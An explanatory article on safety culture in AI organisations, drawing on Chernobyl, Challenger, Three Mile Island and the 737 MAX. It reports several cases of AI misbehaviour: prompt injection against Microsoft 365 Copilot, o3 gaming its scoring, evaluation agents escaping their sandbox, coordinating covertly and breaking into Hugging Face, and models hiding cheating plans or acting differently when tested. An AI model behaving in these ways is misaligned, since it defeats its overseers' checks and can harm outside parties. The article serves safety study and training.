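# Safety culture in organisations that build and use AI: training, reporting channels and incentives

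## What safety culture means for an AI organisation

Safety culture is the set of shared beliefs, habits and arrangements that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety in practice. The term comes from the nuclear power industry and is now used in other hazardous settings, such as offshore oil platforms and hospitals. In a company that builds or uses AI, safety culture includes whether engineers report worrying test results, whether managers delay anything in response, and whether the company rewards people with pay for finding problems or only for shipping products. It also includes written safety rules, but these are often a poor guide to the rest of the culture.

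### Origin in the Chernobyl reports

On 26 April 1986, a power surge during a test destroyed reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. That August, Soviet scientists explained the accident at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based intergovernmental body for nuclear energy. They put nearly all the blame on the operators. The agency's panel of outside experts, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), found this account plausible and coined the term "safety culture" in a summary published that September.

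Six years later the panel changed its mind about much of this, in the IAEA report *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). The operators had made bad decisions, such as rewriting the test plan on the spot instead of stopping when they could not reach the planned power level. But the emergency shutdown system was also dangerous. Each control rod had a length of graphite attached below it. When a fully withdrawn rod dropped into the core, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the channel and briefly sped up the reaction there. Full insertion took 18 seconds. Staff at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, had discovered the effect in 1983, but nobody corrected the rods. An accident at Leningrad in 1975 had been an even earlier warning, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know its cause. The panel concluded that safety culture had been deficient among designers and regulators as well as at the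 plant.

After that revision, it was hard to use the term as a euphemism for operator carelessness. By the same reasoning, an AI company's safety culture includes those who design a model's training, those who set its deadlines and those who approve its release.

Readers of the panel's 1988 report on basic safety principles had asked it to clarify the phrase "safety culture", so it wrote a definition. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually called INSAG-4, describes an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that makes sure, "as an overriding priority", that questions of nuclear plant safety "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The agency's 2016 wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, drops the reference to nuclear plants. Because attention has to match the significance of the issue, a grave hazard must be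 able to halt production, but a trivial one need not.

The panel also expected managers to respond, "But this is what we do already". It therefore looked for visible signs of the underlying attitudes. INSAG-4 suggests asking, for example, whether staff follow procedures when a quicker method is available, and whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens.

### Beliefs, behaviour and structures

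The INSAG definition combines several things that don't always occur together. In *Towards a Model of Safety Culture*, the psychologist Dominic Cooper (2000) separated them into what people believe, what they do, and what systems surround them. RSSB, Britain's rail safety body, describes the same division more plainly in *A useful safety culture framework* as how people feel, what people do, and what the organisation has.

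Chernobyl failed on every count: the Soviet regulator was not independent, many sound requirements went unenforced, and the operators improvised. The IAEA's panel remarked that people at the plant seem to have regarded switching off reactor protection "rather lightly".

An AI company can easily have one part of a safety culture without the others. Its researchers may worry sincerely about dangerous models, and its website may carry a detailed safety policy, while its testing team gets four days to do three weeks' work. Cooper argues that the parts affect one another, so programmes that try to change attitudes but not jobs and systems, or the reverse, tend to fail. Cooper also doubts that a large organisation has a single culture, since departments and ranks differ. An AI company's research and sales groups may disagree about what counts as ready for release. This is awkward for managers but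 useful, because people with different assumptions notice different problems.

### Four neighbouring terms

Safety climate is what staff say in a survey, at one point in time, about how seriously their workplace takes safety. The idea goes back to Dov Zohar's 1980 study of 20 Israeli factories, which Judge, Mosher and Simpson describe in *Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis to Identify Factors Influencing Safety Climate*. Washburn, writing for the US National Safety Council, calls climate a snapshot of culture and says it can shift when operations fall behind. Engineers might rate their company's commitment to safety highly in a quiet month and poorly in the two weeks before a late launch, even if its policies haven't changed. Surveys are cheap to run, and Cooper complains that researchers have treated them as a measure of the whole culture.

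In a just culture, people can report honest mistakes without punishment, but the organisation still sanctions reckless acts. The psychologist James Reason (2000) argues in *Human error* that an organisation cannot find the situations that repeatedly lead to errors without reports of mishaps and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). People will not file reports unless they trust how the organisation will respond, and that trust requires a shared understanding of which acts deserve blame. Few acts do; Reason cites a finding that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless. An AI company with a just culture would not punish an engineer who admits to accidentally training a model on its own test questions, but it would punish one who knowingly switched off a monitor to meet a deadline.

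European aviation law has adopted the idea. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), front-line staff are not punished for decisions that fit their experience and training, but they can be punished for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. These terms are hard to apply. Sidney Dekker objects in *Just culture* that someone has to decide where the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct falls, so a great deal depends on who decides. This objection is especially strong in AI, a young profession with few settled standards for competent safety testing.

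Psychological safety is the belief within a team that speaking up will not bring humiliation or punishment. A new employee relies on it when asking, in front of a director, why a test score improved overnight. Amy Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, studied 51 teams in a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety engaged in more learning behaviour, which was in turn associated with better performance. A team's confidence in its own ability had no such link to learning once Edmondson took psychological safety into account. The study covered only one company and found associations, not causes, but it suggests that very able and confident teams, like those in many AI laboratories, will not necessarily speak candidly.

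A high-reliability organisation runs hazardous operations for long periods with very few accidents. The standard example is a US Navy aircraft carrier, whose crew launches and lands jets on a crowded deck at sea. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, described carrier flight operations as the most extreme of the activities their group had studied, with the greatest tension between safety and efficiency. According to Reason, such organisations follow the ordinary hierarchy in routine times and hand control to the experts on the spot in an emergency. They expect to make errors, practise for the familiar ones and try to imagine new ones. People disagree about whether such an organisation can be built on purpose.

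### How AI systems fail

One hazard that a safety culture in AI has to manage is a lack of technical robustness. Technical robustness is a system's ability to behave as intended despite unfamiliar inputs, deliberate attacks and its own errors.

AI models can fail on unfamiliar inputs because they learn any pattern that predicts the right answer in their training data, including patterns that don't hold elsewhere. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, then tested it on images from hospitals not included in the training data. In three of five comparisons it did significantly worse than on images from the original hospitals, and a buyer could not have predicted this from the original test scores. The network could tell which hospital an image came from, which helped it predict pneumonia during training because the disease was far more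 common in some hospitals' images than in others'. That clue didn't help with images from new hospitals.

An attacker can also write the input. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's email and documents. An attacker could email an employee instructions that looked like ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send internal data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers.

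Other failures can happen without unusual data or an attacker. Training rewards a model for something measurable, and the model may learn to pursue the measurement instead of the purpose behind it. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to make a piece of code run faster. The program o3 wrote got an excellent score, but it did so by searching the scoring software for the correct answer, which that software had already computed, and returning it. It also disabled a step that the software needed to measure the time properly.

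Developers have some standard defences. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail so that the company finds weaknesses before release. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a risk threshold. At a launch gate, named people must approve the safety evidence before the release can go ahead.

All of these still require judgement, because the evidence is seldom clear. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that many proposals for regulation would let test results decide whether a company may develop or deploy a model further. Yet rewording a test prompt can change the results considerably, and testers cannot anticipate every dangerous ability. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Experts also disagree about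 who has to prove what. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Righetti, who looks for tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to show that it is safe. Any organisation that makes release depend on tests has to settle this question, whether or not it writes the answer down, because it must either hold or release a model whose results are ambiguous.

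### Who can see a problem, and who can fix it

Organisations that work with AI have different roles. Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose models. Smaller developers train narrower models or adapt models that others have trained. Deployers use AI systems in their own work, or offer them to others, without having trained the models.

| | Can see | Can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Training data and methods, internal test results, unreleased versions, patterns of use across many customers | The model itself, its safeguards, the timing of its release |
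| Smaller developer | Its own data and tests, but little of how a borrowed model came about | Its own training and the filters around the model, but seldom a flaw in a borrowed model |
| Deployer | Who uses the system, for what, and what goes wrong afterwards | Access to data, human checks, staff training, the choice not to use the system |

A deployer can fix more than readers may infer from the last row of the table. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), argues that people who talk about "AI safety" mistake a component for a system, and advises organisations to build safe systems around the AI they have rather than wait for safe AI. A hospital cannot retrain an X-ray model, but it can test the model on its own patients before any doctor relies on it. The advice has limits. Microsoft's customers could restrict what Copilot could read, but only Microsoft could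 repair it. And when a model has learned to game its scores, a deployer may notice odd results but be unable to trace them to their cause in training. The people who notice the problem and the people who can fix it work for different companies, much as the staff at Leningrad, Ignalina and Chernobyl each had part of the information they all needed.

### Manheim's case, and the obstacles

David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, argued in 2023 that AI needs a culture of safety because most other safety measures depend on one. Audits, standards and risk analysis help people who already want to work safely do so, and shared norms make bad actors easier to notice and discourage. If people do not care about safety, the measures become box-ticking. Fraudulent companies pass audits, for example, and car makers have cheated on emissions tests.

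One could object that firm rules produce the caring, rather than the other way round. INSAG-4 partly supports this, since it says that management builds the framework first and staff attitudes form in response. But it also says that good practices are not enough if they are carried out mechanically, which is Manheim's point. The two positions differ mostly over whether to start with rules or with attitudes.

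Manheim describes several obstacles to building a safety culture in AI. A safety culture usually rests on agreement about the risks, and the AI field has none. CASMI's *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence* describes a January 2023 workshop held to work out what was preventing the field from defining safety. In other industries, daily exposure to danger keeps people careful, but Manheim thinks most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on somebody else. Checklists and drills, which are the usual way to maintain a safety culture, suit known and present hazards better than unknown ones. AI also inherited its habits from academia, where openness is the norm and few researchers think about harm from their own work, and from start-ups that prize speed. These habits are hard to change once they are established. Manheim adds that AI companies do not put safety ahead of profit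 as airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals do, and do not hire for safety.

Some of these obstacles are more serious than others. The comparison with nuclear power makes that industry look safer than it was, since the Soviet industry ran plainly hazardous machines and ignored a known fault in them for three years. Lack of exposure is now less of an obstacle for everyday failures, because prompt injection and gamed tests turn up in ordinary engineering work, but it remains one for catastrophes that no one has yet experienced. The problem with routines looks the most serious. Manheim suggests forward-looking risk analysis, red-teaming and audits as substitutes. Audits work best once a company already cares about safety, he cautions, though they can at least make a lack of safety common knowledge. High-reliability organisations offer some encouragement because they routinely imagine new failures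 as well as rehearsing old ones.

An AI organisation with a safety culture needs someone to notice when its tolerance for risk is gradually rising, a drift known as normalisation of deviance. Staff need training in how systems fail and a way to raise concerns with people who can act on them. If that leads nowhere, they need a route outside the company (whistleblowing), with protection from retaliation, meaning any adverse treatment for having spoken. Companies need to learn about one another's incidents and near misses. Pay and promotion have to reward safety work, or at least not penalise it, and someone must have the power to delay a launch. The organisation has to turn government guidance into everyday practice. It also needs a way to tell whether these measures prevent accidents, because a survey and an accident-free period that may be due to luck are not enough.

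## How organisations come to accept growing risk

Normalisation of deviance is the gradual acceptance of a departure from a safety norm because it has not yet caused an accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 with a fault that engineers had documented for years. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

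### The Challenger O-rings

Each of the shuttle's booster rockets was built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. The design did not allow for hot gas damaging the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found such damage and recorded it openly. But the shuttle had landed safely, and later flights with eroded rings did too.

NASA came to treat the erosion as an expected result with a known tolerance instead of a warning. On a flight in January 1985, gas eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. Tests had shown that a ring failed only when the cut was about three times as deep, so officials said the joint had a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, thought this was a misuse of the term. If a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through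 under a normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its design has already failed. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer on the OECD's AI policy site, quotes Feynman's observation that under a tight schedule, officials alter the safety criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", so that they can still certify flights in time.

By the night before the launch, the burden of proof had also shifted. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued for a postponement because the forecast was below freezing and the cold might stop the rings from sealing. NASA managers pushed back, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the commission that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, the reverse of a normal review. They couldn't, because no shuttle had flown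 in such cold.

Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The 24 safe missions before Challenger's last flight could not show which estimate was right. A run of 24 safe flights would happen about 79% of the time if the true risk was 1 in 100 (0.99^24 ≈ 0.79), and almost always if it was 1 in 100,000. The record therefore favoured the managers' figure over the engineers' by only about 1.3 to 1. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5.

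### Did the managers know?

On Vaughan's account, the people who approved the Challenger launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. The schedule mattered mostly because it made weak arguments for flying look good enough. Vaughan rejects the "amoral calculator" model, in which decision-makers knowingly violate a safety norm when they judge that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Under that model, the managers would have understood the danger and accepted it to keep their schedule. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) agree with Vaughan in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*.

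The two explanations call for different remedies. Fines and prosecutions can deter managers who knowingly take a risk, but not those who don't see it. Extra rules may not help either, since the engineers raised their concerns through the proper channels and managers followed the proper process when they overruled them. Barkett and colleagues therefore want AI companies to teach staff about the drift by name, and to require new evidence that each more capable model is safe, even if the last release went well.

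### Four mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from earlier research on organisational disasters:

- Production pressure: deadlines and competition make safety work look like friction, until those who urge caution have to justify it.
- False assurance from past success: people treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- Structural secrecy: the division of labour and the reporting hierarchy keep safety information from those who could act on it, even though nobody is hiding anything.
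- Weakened independent oversight: a regulator and the industry it regulates become more collaborative over time, and the regulator checks less.

Challenger mainly illustrates production pressure and false assurance. The paper illustrates structural secrecy with the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators there had become used to handling small faults without reporting or analysing them. When a relief valve stuck open, they misread the state of the reactor. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at another American plant, Davis-Besse, but the lessons had not reached them.

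The Boeing 737 MAX is the paper's example of weakened oversight. When Airbus announced a more efficient rival, Boeing chose to modify its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. This was faster and cheaper, and it spared airlines from retraining pilots in simulators. The larger new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the nose down. MCAS was originally a minor system for rare situations, but Boeing then gave it more authority and made it depend on a single sensor. Each time, an assessment found the change acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

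The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to catch such problems, but Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis as the agency's authorised representatives. According to a later investigation by Congress, some FAA engineers objected to how the agency was certifying the plane, but their managers overruled them. After decades of mostly successful work with Boeing, the FAA had come to trust the company instead of checking its work.

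Unintentional drift explains only part of what happened at Boeing. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. An organisation can drift while some of its staff knowingly mislead others, and weak oversight makes both harder to detect.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, acting on their own over many steps. They ran in isolated computer environments, with some safeguards off so that the test would measure their full ability. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack over six days, and about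 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to figures from METR, the evaluator, in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The incident followed several weeks of warnings. The table draws on OpenAI's summary from that August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and its accompanying technical report.

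| Date (2026) | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents in the evaluation using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
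| 4–6 July | An outage, then evidence that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they knew of |
| 7 July | No new warning | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 8–13 July | No alert that led staff to the intrusion | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face |
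| 19–21 July | An alert about unusual activity | Staff began stopping runs, connected the activity to Hugging Face and told the public, five days after Hugging Face's own disclosure |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) singles out the decision of 27 June, which is the closest parallel to the O-rings. Responders had found agents communicating in a way that nobody had approved, and they judged this tolerable. OpenAI's account of that day gives the advice but not the reasoning behind it. The decision would be an example of normalisation of deviance if staff had become used to models misbehaving in tests, but not if they had simply misjudged something new.

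The restart on 7 July fits the pattern less well, because OpenAI had treated the compromise as a security incident and made real repairs. But the people in charge did not realise that agents with separate tasks had been cooperating for weeks. Within about a day, the agents had found another way to cooperate.

OpenAI also had a tool that might have prevented the breach. It was already using monitors to read models' written reasoning on many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. The evaluations were dangerous, yet they ran with less protection than its customers' chatbots had. When OpenAI later applied its current monitoring system to the records, it found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had tuned the monitors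 to the kinds of behaviour found in the incident.

Outsiders have examined the agents' behaviour more closely than the staff's decisions. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work for METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. They say that, apart from redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they examined what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July, so their investigation leaves out the observation in late May. The published account of who knew what, and why the tests continued, comes largely from OpenAI, which says it is still reviewing those decisions. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some matters remained undisclosed.

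### How well the mechanisms fit AI companies

Structural secrecy is the best-supported explanation. In OpenAI's own account, one team saw the danger signs, and weeks later another team made decisions without understanding them. The same problem occurred at Three Mile Island, and it could have happened at OpenAI even if everyone there cared enough about safety. Barkett and colleagues add that testers may document a problem but have no authority over the release.

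Production pressure is certainly present, but its effects are harder to establish. When Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024, he complained that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. Barkett and colleagues claim that the burden of proof in AI has already shifted as it did at NASA. The works they cite for this include a game-theoretic model of an AI race and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, neither of which is a study of how a present-day company decides on a launch. Pressure to ship does not always determine what a company does. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the latest models it intended to release, although only after agents had attacked another company in the Hugging Face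 incident. In early October it shelved the launch of a model called Astra that had failed its safety tests.

False assurance works differently in AI. NASA flew much the same boosters each time, so an earlier flight was at least a test of the same design. An AI company replaces its models every few months, and a safe year with one model is weaker evidence that a more capable successor will be safe. A chatbot may hold more conversations in an hour than the shuttle flew missions in 30 years, which makes its record good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare ones or about abilities that the older model did not have. Developers do test each new model, which should help, but Barkett and colleagues point out that models have often passed standard tests while behaving badly in ways the tests did not cover.

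Barkett and colleagues call the erosion of oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four mechanisms in AI. "Erosion" is an odd word for it, because AI developers have never had a regulator comparable to the FAA, which had legal authority over Boeing and delegated much of the work to the company. The paper itself describes AI governance as embryonic. But frontier developers do write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed, much as Boeing's employees certified its aircraft. Outside experts also struggle to keep up, because people learn to evaluate the most advanced systems largely by building them. The METR and Redwood investigation shows that outsiders can do useful work at a developer, but the investigators were there for only a few days, after the damage, and with the company's cooperation.

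The paper also claims that AI companies face all four mechanisms at once, whereas each historical case showed only one. This is doubtful, since its own account of Boeing includes both competitive pressure and weak oversight. It argues more persuasively that AI problems are harder to see. An engineer can measure how deeply gas has burned into a rubber ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's strange behaviour is a warning or normal for such models.

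AI companies have one advantage over NASA and Boeing: they talk about these risks constantly and employ many people to study them. Barkett and colleagues concede this, but doubt that awareness is enough if the organisation's structure stays the same. They admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

### What three disasters cannot show

Barkett and colleagues chose Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which they did because these were disasters. The cases can show how drift happens but, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge, not how often it ends in catastrophe. Estimating that would require knowing how many organisations had tight schedules, poor internal communication and friendly regulators but no major accident.

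Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalised deviance in every industry it covered, including aviation, healthcare and rail, and they take this as support for their theory. But if normalised deviance is present almost everywhere, finding it at an AI company is only weak evidence that a catastrophe is coming, because most organisations with the same signs carry on without one. Hindsight also makes warning signs seem more predictive than they were. Records of eroded O-rings look damning now, but NASA was living with many other anomalies at the time, and most of them never caused a disaster.

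*Reflections on safety* praises SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme for submarine hulls that began after the loss of the USS Thresher in 1963. The Navy has not lost a submarine certified under the programme since. The USS Scorpion, lost in 1968, had not been certified, partly because of schedule pressure. The programme's record suggests that an organisation under pressure can hold to a standard for decades, but it is only one programme, selected for the essay because it worked.

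An AI company that relaxes its safety framework may be drifting, or it may have learned that an earlier rule was badly designed. Barkett and colleagues suggest that if companies are learning, their revisions should follow new information about safety, whereas if they are drifting, revisions should follow competitors' moves and the language should become more permissive over time. The paper proposes testing this on policies that companies have already published, but does not carry out the test. It therefore shows only that conditions at AI companies are consistent with drift, which is a weaker claim than its abstract suggests.

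### Trial and error

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he spent three and a half years at the company, where he led the drafting of its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches.

Robinson objects to OpenAI's standard method itself, whereas Vaughan's normalisation of deviance means slipping away from a standard. OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", he wrote, as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). The company calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases systems in stages, sees what goes wrong and improves the safeguards. Robinson argues that this guarantees periodic failures, because the company learns what to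 fix from them. As models become more capable, the failures become larger. A chatbot that gives bad answers does limited harm before its developer repairs it, but Robinson asks readers to imagine autonomous agents that act like ransomware gangs and lock up hospitals, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

According to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, Robinson counts the Hugging Face incident as one such failure and describes a later one. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, and a monitor raised an alarm about a model in training. But the system did not shut the model down, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. Robinson describes his colleagues as smart and hard-working and doesn't blame them, but he says he never met one with practical experience of keeping aircraft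 flying or reactors from melting down. He wants AI companies to borrow layered safeguards and slow, careful planning from those industries, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He also wants better science for making models choose safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much stronger ones. Current tests cannot fully establish whether models do so, because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and may behave differently afterwards.

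In OpenAI's immediate reply, a spokesperson said that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The spokesperson said it was also making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. If OpenAI keeps to that last commitment, it would directly address Robinson's concern, because failures would stop growing faster than the company's ability to contain them. OpenAI could also point to sacrifices it had already made. It had shelved Astra, kept its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to security and safety work.

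The general case for iterative deployment is strong. Some failures appear only in use. The X-ray model that did worse at unfamiliar hospitals had looked fine on its original test data, and more careful planning with the same data would not have revealed the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that gradual releases also give the public and governments time to understand the technology and adapt. A company that kept its models private for years might avoid small public failures but then release something far more powerful to a world with no experience of it. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, says in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* that real-world deployment strengthens research by "accelerating feedback". The industries that Robinson admires learned much of what they know from accidents.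 They could not have planned all their safeguards in advance, and AI companies probably can't either.

The Hugging Face incident supports both sides. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and it ran without the protections that customers' models have. In later tests, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and software cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Defenders of iterative deployment can argue that OpenAI's safeguards for public use were good and that the mistake was leaving them off. But releasing a model in stages can't protect people if the model escapes before the first release. For systems like this one, trial and error begins inside the company and can still harm outsiders who never agreed to take part.

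The disagreement is therefore partly about which failures are small enough to learn from. A company can recover from an incident that exposes some of its private data, though the incident is still bad. Robinson's argument is strongest where a single failure could be irreversible, while OpenAI's is strongest where failures are frequent, visible and easy to fix. It is hard to know in advance which kind of failure will happen next.

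Barkett and colleagues also support releasing in stages, but only if a company has to show that a system is safe before moving to the next stage, rather than continuing until someone proves it dangerous. OpenAI has adopted a similar rule for its most severe alerts. Responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the monitors had rated the alert of 27 June as severe, the on-call staff would have needed a reason to let the run continue under this rule.

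## Training developers and deployers in robustness and safety

Giving responders 30 minutes to show that an alarm is false only helps if they can tell a false alarm from a real one. Developers and deployers need different training for this. A developer's staff must find out how a model fails before customers do, while a deployer's staff must notice when a model they did not build gives them a wrong answer.

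Researchers have studied safety training in factories, hospitals and aviation for decades. The training reliably increases people's knowledge and changes some of what they do at work, but the evidence that it prevents accidents is much weaker. Comparable trials with AI engineers are scarce, so much of the case for training them relies on analogy with these other fields.

### What developers should be able to do

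Managers can check more easily whether a course worked if they list what people should be able to do afterwards. Often they list only topics, such as robustness or ethics. For developers, four abilities correspond to common ways AI systems fail.

Engineers should be able to test a model on shifted data, which differs from the data it was trained on. In a 2025 paper in *JAMA Network Open*, Suhana Bedi and colleagues took 68 multiple-choice questions from a medical benchmark and replaced each right answer with "None of the other answers". A model that had worked out the answer should have rejected the remaining options and chosen the new one. All six models scored lower than on the original questions, by roughly 9 to 38 percentage points. Some of the drop may come from the format, which people also find harder, so trainees should learn to check what else they changed by accident. The models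 are now old, but the method takes little work and can be used on most multiple-choice tests.

A second ability is recognising prompt injection, the kind of attack to which Microsoft 365 Copilot was vulnerable. In a public competition that Andy Zou and colleagues described in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI agents and got them to break their rules more than 60,000 times. Only about 3% of attempts succeeded, but an attacker can keep trying. In October 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, adapting their method to each, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the inventors of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

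Because the attacker chooses the text, learning to spot suspicious text helps engineers less than learning to draw a diagram of a system and mark where it reads content from strangers, where it can reach private data and where it can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and Copilot had all three parts. Removing any one of them stops this kind of theft, whatever the attacker writes.

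Developers also need to notice when a model is exploiting its scoring rule. In June 2025 METR reported that o3 had gamed the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1% of attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR thought this was probably because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks. Trainees should learn to check what the model can access and to read the transcripts of the best-scoring runs first.

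For practice, instructors can use tasks that nobody can pass without cheating. Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini created such tasks in 2025 by changing software tests to contradict the written instructions. In one version, GPT-5 passed about three-quarters of the tasks, all by cheating. Trainees also need to know which fixes backfire. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing in its reasoning that it planned to cheat, it learned to leave out the plan and kept cheating.

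The hardest skill is judging whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Later in 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that a model took more covert actions against its instructions when they altered its reasoning to make it less aware of being tested.

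There is no settled method for testing models that may recognise they are being tested. Trainees can compare a model's behaviour in artificial and realistic versions of the same task, search its reasoning for remarks about being tested, and check the results against records of real use. They should also be willing to report that a result is inconclusive, even though this is hard when a launch is near.

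### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Suppose a company runs 3,000 independent tests on a model and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)^3,000. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / 3,000 ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. If the true rate were above 0.1%, the company would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. But at a rate of 0.1%, 10 million uses would still produce about 10,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 tests are too few to tell. To lower the bound to one failure in 10 million uses, the company would need about 30 million tests without a failure. By the same method, the shuttle's 24 safe missions put an upper bound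 of about 12% on the chance of losing a shuttle on any given mission, far above even the engineers' estimate.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) notes that most AI researchers would consider a 99.9% success rate excellent, but that the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophic failure. Designers of commercial aircraft aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Navaie doesn't want AI companies to adopt that figure, because they lack the accident records and stable conditions that make it meaningful. Navaie instead proposes that companies demand stronger evidence as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse.

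The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the marking catches every failure. A tester who writes 30 questions and rewords each one 100 times has 3,000 tests. If the rewordings of each question pass or fail together, they provide only about as much evidence as 30 independent tests, and the upper bound rises to about 10%. If all 3,000 tests are independent but the marking software misses half of all failures, the bound doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

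Attackers break the assumption that tests resemble real use, because they search for failures that ordinary users come across only by chance. If a model fails on 0.1% of inputs, someone who tries 3,000 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that causes a failure. They can then reuse that input and post it online, and the model may fail close to 100% of the time for anyone who copies it.

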